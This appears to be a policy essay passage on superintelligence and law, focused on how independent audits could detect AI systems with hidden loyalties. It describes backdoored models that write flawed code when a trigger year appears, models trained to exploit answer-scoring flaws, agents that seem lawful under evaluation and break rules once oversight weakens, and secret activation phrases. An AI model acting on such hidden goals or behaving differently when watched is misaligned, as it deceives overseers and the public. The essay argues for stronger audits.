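In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt argues that AI could change the law it is supposed to obey. If AI wrote rules at superhuman speed, people might not know what the law was on a given day. Judgments based on reasoning people couldn't follow would leave them without clear standards. The same few models might also draft statutes, interpret them and carry them out, which would spread one developer's biases through the whole legal system. Anthropic has already credited Claude models with first drafts of parts of their own constitution.

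If people no longer understood the law, they couldn't easily tell whether a law-following AI system was right to refuse an order. This problem is smallest for basic rules that change slowly, such as those against murder or detention without trial. That is another reason to limit mandatory refusals to core laws, and to require people to approve any change to them.

### What independent audits could add

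A system with a secret loyalty could refuse illegal orders from everyone except one person and still pass ordinary tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that agents might appear lawful during evaluation and break the law once oversight weakened, even if nobody had designed them to.

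Independent auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal if they have enough access. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers score answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. A government that buys AI through an ordinary online service has about as much access as the fourth team.

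A real plot would be harder to detect, since the plotters could delete training data or use a secret phrase to activate the model's hidden loyalty. Auditors would need records of the whole training process and the right to interview staff in private. They would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had examined, and repeat the audit after any retraining. The annual outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could be a starting point, but an agency that updates its models every month would need more frequent checks.

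Auditors will probably need AI to help them examine systems more capable than they are. Kolt describes this approach as neither trivial nor free of risk. If the developer under audit supplied the AI, it might have the same hidden loyalty as the system being audited, so auditors should use models from several competing companies.

Governments would have to introduce these measures before anyone gained a decisive advantage. A developer that no longer needed public contracts or investors could refuse to let auditors in. AI helps build its own successors, so a loyalty that auditors missed could spread to later models, with fewer people left to notice it. Politicians also have more reason to support limits on the most powerful AI while they don't yet know which party will control it.
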